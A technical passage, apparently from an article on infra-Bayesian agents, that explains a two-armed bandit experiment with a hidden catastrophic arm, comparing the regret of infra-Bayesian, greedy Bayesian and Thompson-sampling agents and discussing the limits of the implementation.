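The last test does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The paper calls this arm a trap, though it isn't one in Kosoy's sense, because an agent can still switch arms after the loss. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but assumes the worst about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal's team measured regret against a player who knows everything about the world.

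| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 steps with a 1% chance of the large loss at each pull. The dangerous arm then averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the dangerous arm, and 960 to 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior usually keeps pulling that arm until the first large loss, which came in 65% of its runs. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, did little better with the same wrong prior.

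The Bayesian doesn't need a nearly correct prior to avoid this. If it assigns probability $q$ to a risky world, the better-paying arm is worth $0.7-10q$ per pull, and the other is worth 0.3. A greedy Bayesian therefore avoids the better-paying arm when $q$ is above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that nobody has to choose $q$.

In a safe world, the agent's caution gives it a median regret of 39.6, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 steps out of 100. A longer life wouldn't help, because the agent holds one vague law that covers both worlds and has no reason to find out which it is in. Testing by pulling the higher-reward arm until the first disaster would also lose about 960 on average in a risky world, and in a safe world it would take 2,400 steps at 0.4 each to gain that much. An agent with a separate law for the safe world could justify the test over a life of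 many thousands of steps, but not over a hundred.

Aryal's team says that its regret bounds "remain linear", so the average loss per step doesn't shrink with time. This is partly because the team measures regret against someone who knows the odds at every step. In the interval bandit, such a person would do better than always pulling arm 2, but always pulling arm 2 has zero infra-Bayesian regret because it gives the best guarantee that the law permits. The other reason is that the program acts greedily on its beliefs instead of running IUCB or Estimations to Decisions, the algorithms with proven rates. Kosoy and Appel have published no experiments with those algorithms.

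The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no changing state. The team has begun extending it, and considers support for multi-step decisions the most important goal. Appel and Kosoy have shown that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible for such decisions, but their algorithm would take too long to run.
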